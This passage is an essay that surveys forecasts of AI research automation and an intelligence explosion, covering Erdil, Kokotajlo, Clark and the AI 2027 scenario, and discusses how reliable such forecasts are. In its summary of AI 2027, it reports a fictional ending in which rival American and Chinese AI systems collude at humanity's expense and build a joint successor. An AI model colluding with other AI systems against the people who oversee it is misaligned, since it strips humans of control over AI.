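Robin Hanson writes in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he does not take the reported acceleration at face value. He notes that others see it as a one-time jump or a result of companies tuning their models to tests. Even a real acceleration might be mostly limited to mathematics and coding. He adds that economists would expect the total amount employers pay programmers to rise if AI had made them much more productive, but it has not noticeably risen.

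In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of such an explosion above 50%, and thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027.

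Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better software alone can keep AI self-improvement going. Erdil doubts that AI systems with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed outside data could achieve something like ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of training data to disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research. Both still consider an intelligence explosion likely enough that governments need a plan.

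Erdil's expectations have also changed. In April 2025 the Dwarkesh Podcast summarised a conversation with Erdil and a colleague under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades". In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil says some earlier predictions were too cautious. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad about twice as fast as Erdil had expected, and the leading companies' revenue also grew faster than expected.

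In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted in *Import AI 458* that AI systems will be able to design their own successors autonomously by December 2028 (Clark, 2026). He argues that AI improves fairly predictably with computing power and data, and that companies have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars to more computing power. He had also seen colleagues at Anthropic stop writing code and start managing AI systems that wrote it for them.

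Clark forecasts automation, not runaway growth. He has a financial interest in Anthropic's success, though he writes in the essay that an orderly way to slow AI development would probably be good.

### AI 2027

Some forecasters write scenarios that each describe one possible future in detail. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of the year.

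In the AI 2027 scenario, China is the main rival of the United States. Its government brings the country's AI companies together in a single project, built around the fictional company DeepCent, and then steals one of the best models from OpenBrain, the leading American company. The United States is reluctant to slow down because it fears losing its lead. In the ending where neither side slows, the American and Chinese AI systems make a deal at humanity's expense and build a joint successor. Rivalry therefore speeds up the first intelligence explosion, mostly by making people afraid to slow down. It doesn't cause a second one, because the rival AI systems stop competing.

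The scenario's supporting forecasts model only part of it. They try to quantify its core argument, which a reader's comment on the newsletter Interconnects sets out. Companies first build AI that can fully automate research engineering. People working without AI would then need perhaps another five years to automate the rest of AI research. If AI made research five times as fast, this work would take one year. The theft, the governments' decisions and the deal between the AI systems are based on judgement.

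The scenario was also faster than its authors expected. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggests reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five futures would be slower. Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but his median estimate (the year by which he gave it a 50% chance) was 2028. Other authors' medians extended into the early 2030s.

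In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that real progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. The early 2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, was close to what happened. The biggest error in the mid-2026 chapter was its prediction of a Chinese national project, of which there was no sign. Chinese models trailed the American leaders by about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with six in the scenario, though the AI Futures Project thought the index might understate the gap. The leading American companies were also less secure than the scenario predicted.

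An overall grade like this depends on which measures it includes. The newsletter Second Thoughts points out that an earlier grade of 65% relied mainly on measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI's speedup of research, which matters most for an intelligence explosion, was only 17% of the predicted figure. Revenue was 80% of its predicted figure, and one of the scenario's authors replied that it had since overtaken the prediction.

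By November that comparison had reversed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's report to calculate that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a speedup five months ahead of the scenario. Naam, by contrast, finds that the research tasks AI can complete inside OpenAI have lengthened far more slowly than in the scenario.

### The AI Futures Project's current forecasts

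The AI Futures Project now relies more on a mathematical model than on stories. One milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later one is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

In the August update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe a simple method for forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive. They estimate how many times faster AI makes software engineers, subtract one, and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speedup of 20. The remainder must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

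The method depends less on the starting value than on the assumption that steady doubling continues until AI can do the whole job, including the parts it is worst at. If AI made engineers only 1.2 times as fast in August, the date would be just a year later, in May 2029.

The full model also includes growth in computing power and the effect of AI on research. After adjusting its results, Kokotajlo had a median forecast of November 2027 for the arrival of the Automated Coder, Halstead January 2029 and Lifland January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

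The November update brought all these dates forward. Lifland and colleagues all consider a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Simple extrapolations of recent trends put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration.

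The February date is the least convincing of these. Three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's faster estimates, the model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%. The acceleration may have happened anyway by chance, but the model may also be wrong, and keeping only the simulations that fit doesn't correct a mistake in its structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match a smaller acceleration in May, the predicted arrival was later.

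The simple extrapolations don't share that fault, but they aren't independent of each other. Several use Anthropic's data or its employees' estimates of how much AI helps them, and METR's report was the largest single source of evidence for the extrapolations. If that report exaggerates AI's contribution, most of the forecasts will be too early.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved in both directions within two years:

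| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Median of 2028 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |

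The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records the forecast's shift from late 2029 to mid-2028. In January, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Revising a forecast when evidence arrives is good practice, but swings this large show how much each new piece of evidence can move the dates.

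### How much weight the forecasts can bear

People who seem to disagree may be forecasting different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists several meanings of "timelines", from the automation of AI research to the point at which people can no longer change course. Patel's 2030 forecast is for AI that matches the best experts in every field, while Erdil's 2040 forecast is for full automation, so the different milestones may explain part of the ten-year gap. Mowshowitz does disagree with the AI Futures Project, since both use the term "Superhuman AI Researcher" and he puts the chance of one in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

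The AI Futures Project's dates are also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development, so a missed date after a slowdown would not prove the forecast wrong. Anthropic has already delayed training its next model, but the project estimates that this makes only a few days' difference.

The most accessible opinions don't come from a random sample of people. Field and colleagues found ten of their 25 participants through professional contacts and referrals from earlier participants, and most of the others through papers or workshops on closely related subjects. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that belief in imminent self-improvement and superintelligence is concentrated among people who work on AI or belong to a few connected communities. He adds that their views deserve serious attention because some of them are leading scientists or have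 impressive forecasting records.

Such overlap makes it easy to count the same opinion twice. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its authors, but also Clark, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and Eth and Davidson, who produced some of the main estimates of how much AI research speeds up further AI research. The large surveys avoid much of this problem, but most of their respondents have never seen an AI company's internal data.

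Forecasts of earlier milestones have a mixed record. In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to need 27 years to solve problems like the Millennium Prize problems, but OpenAI's agents solved one within three years. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. Other forecasts were too early. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and AI 2027 predicted a Chinese national project, but neither appeared on schedule.

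Even a good record of predicting such milestones would be little evidence that someone can forecast an intelligence explosion, which has never happened. A forecaster could correctly predict every benchmark score up to full automation and still be wrong about what follows, because progress after that point depends on how fast ideas become harder to find when AI does all the work. Forecasts about competition between superintelligent systems are even harder to judge, since they also depend on the outcome of the first explosion.

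Some nearer predictions will soon be testable. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Clark expects a team of people and AI to make a discovery by April 2027 that later wins a Nobel Prize, though the prize could take decades. The Superhuman AI Researcher will be harder to check, because its definition depends on which of two teams a company would rather keep, and companies are unlikely to test this by dismissing all their researchers.
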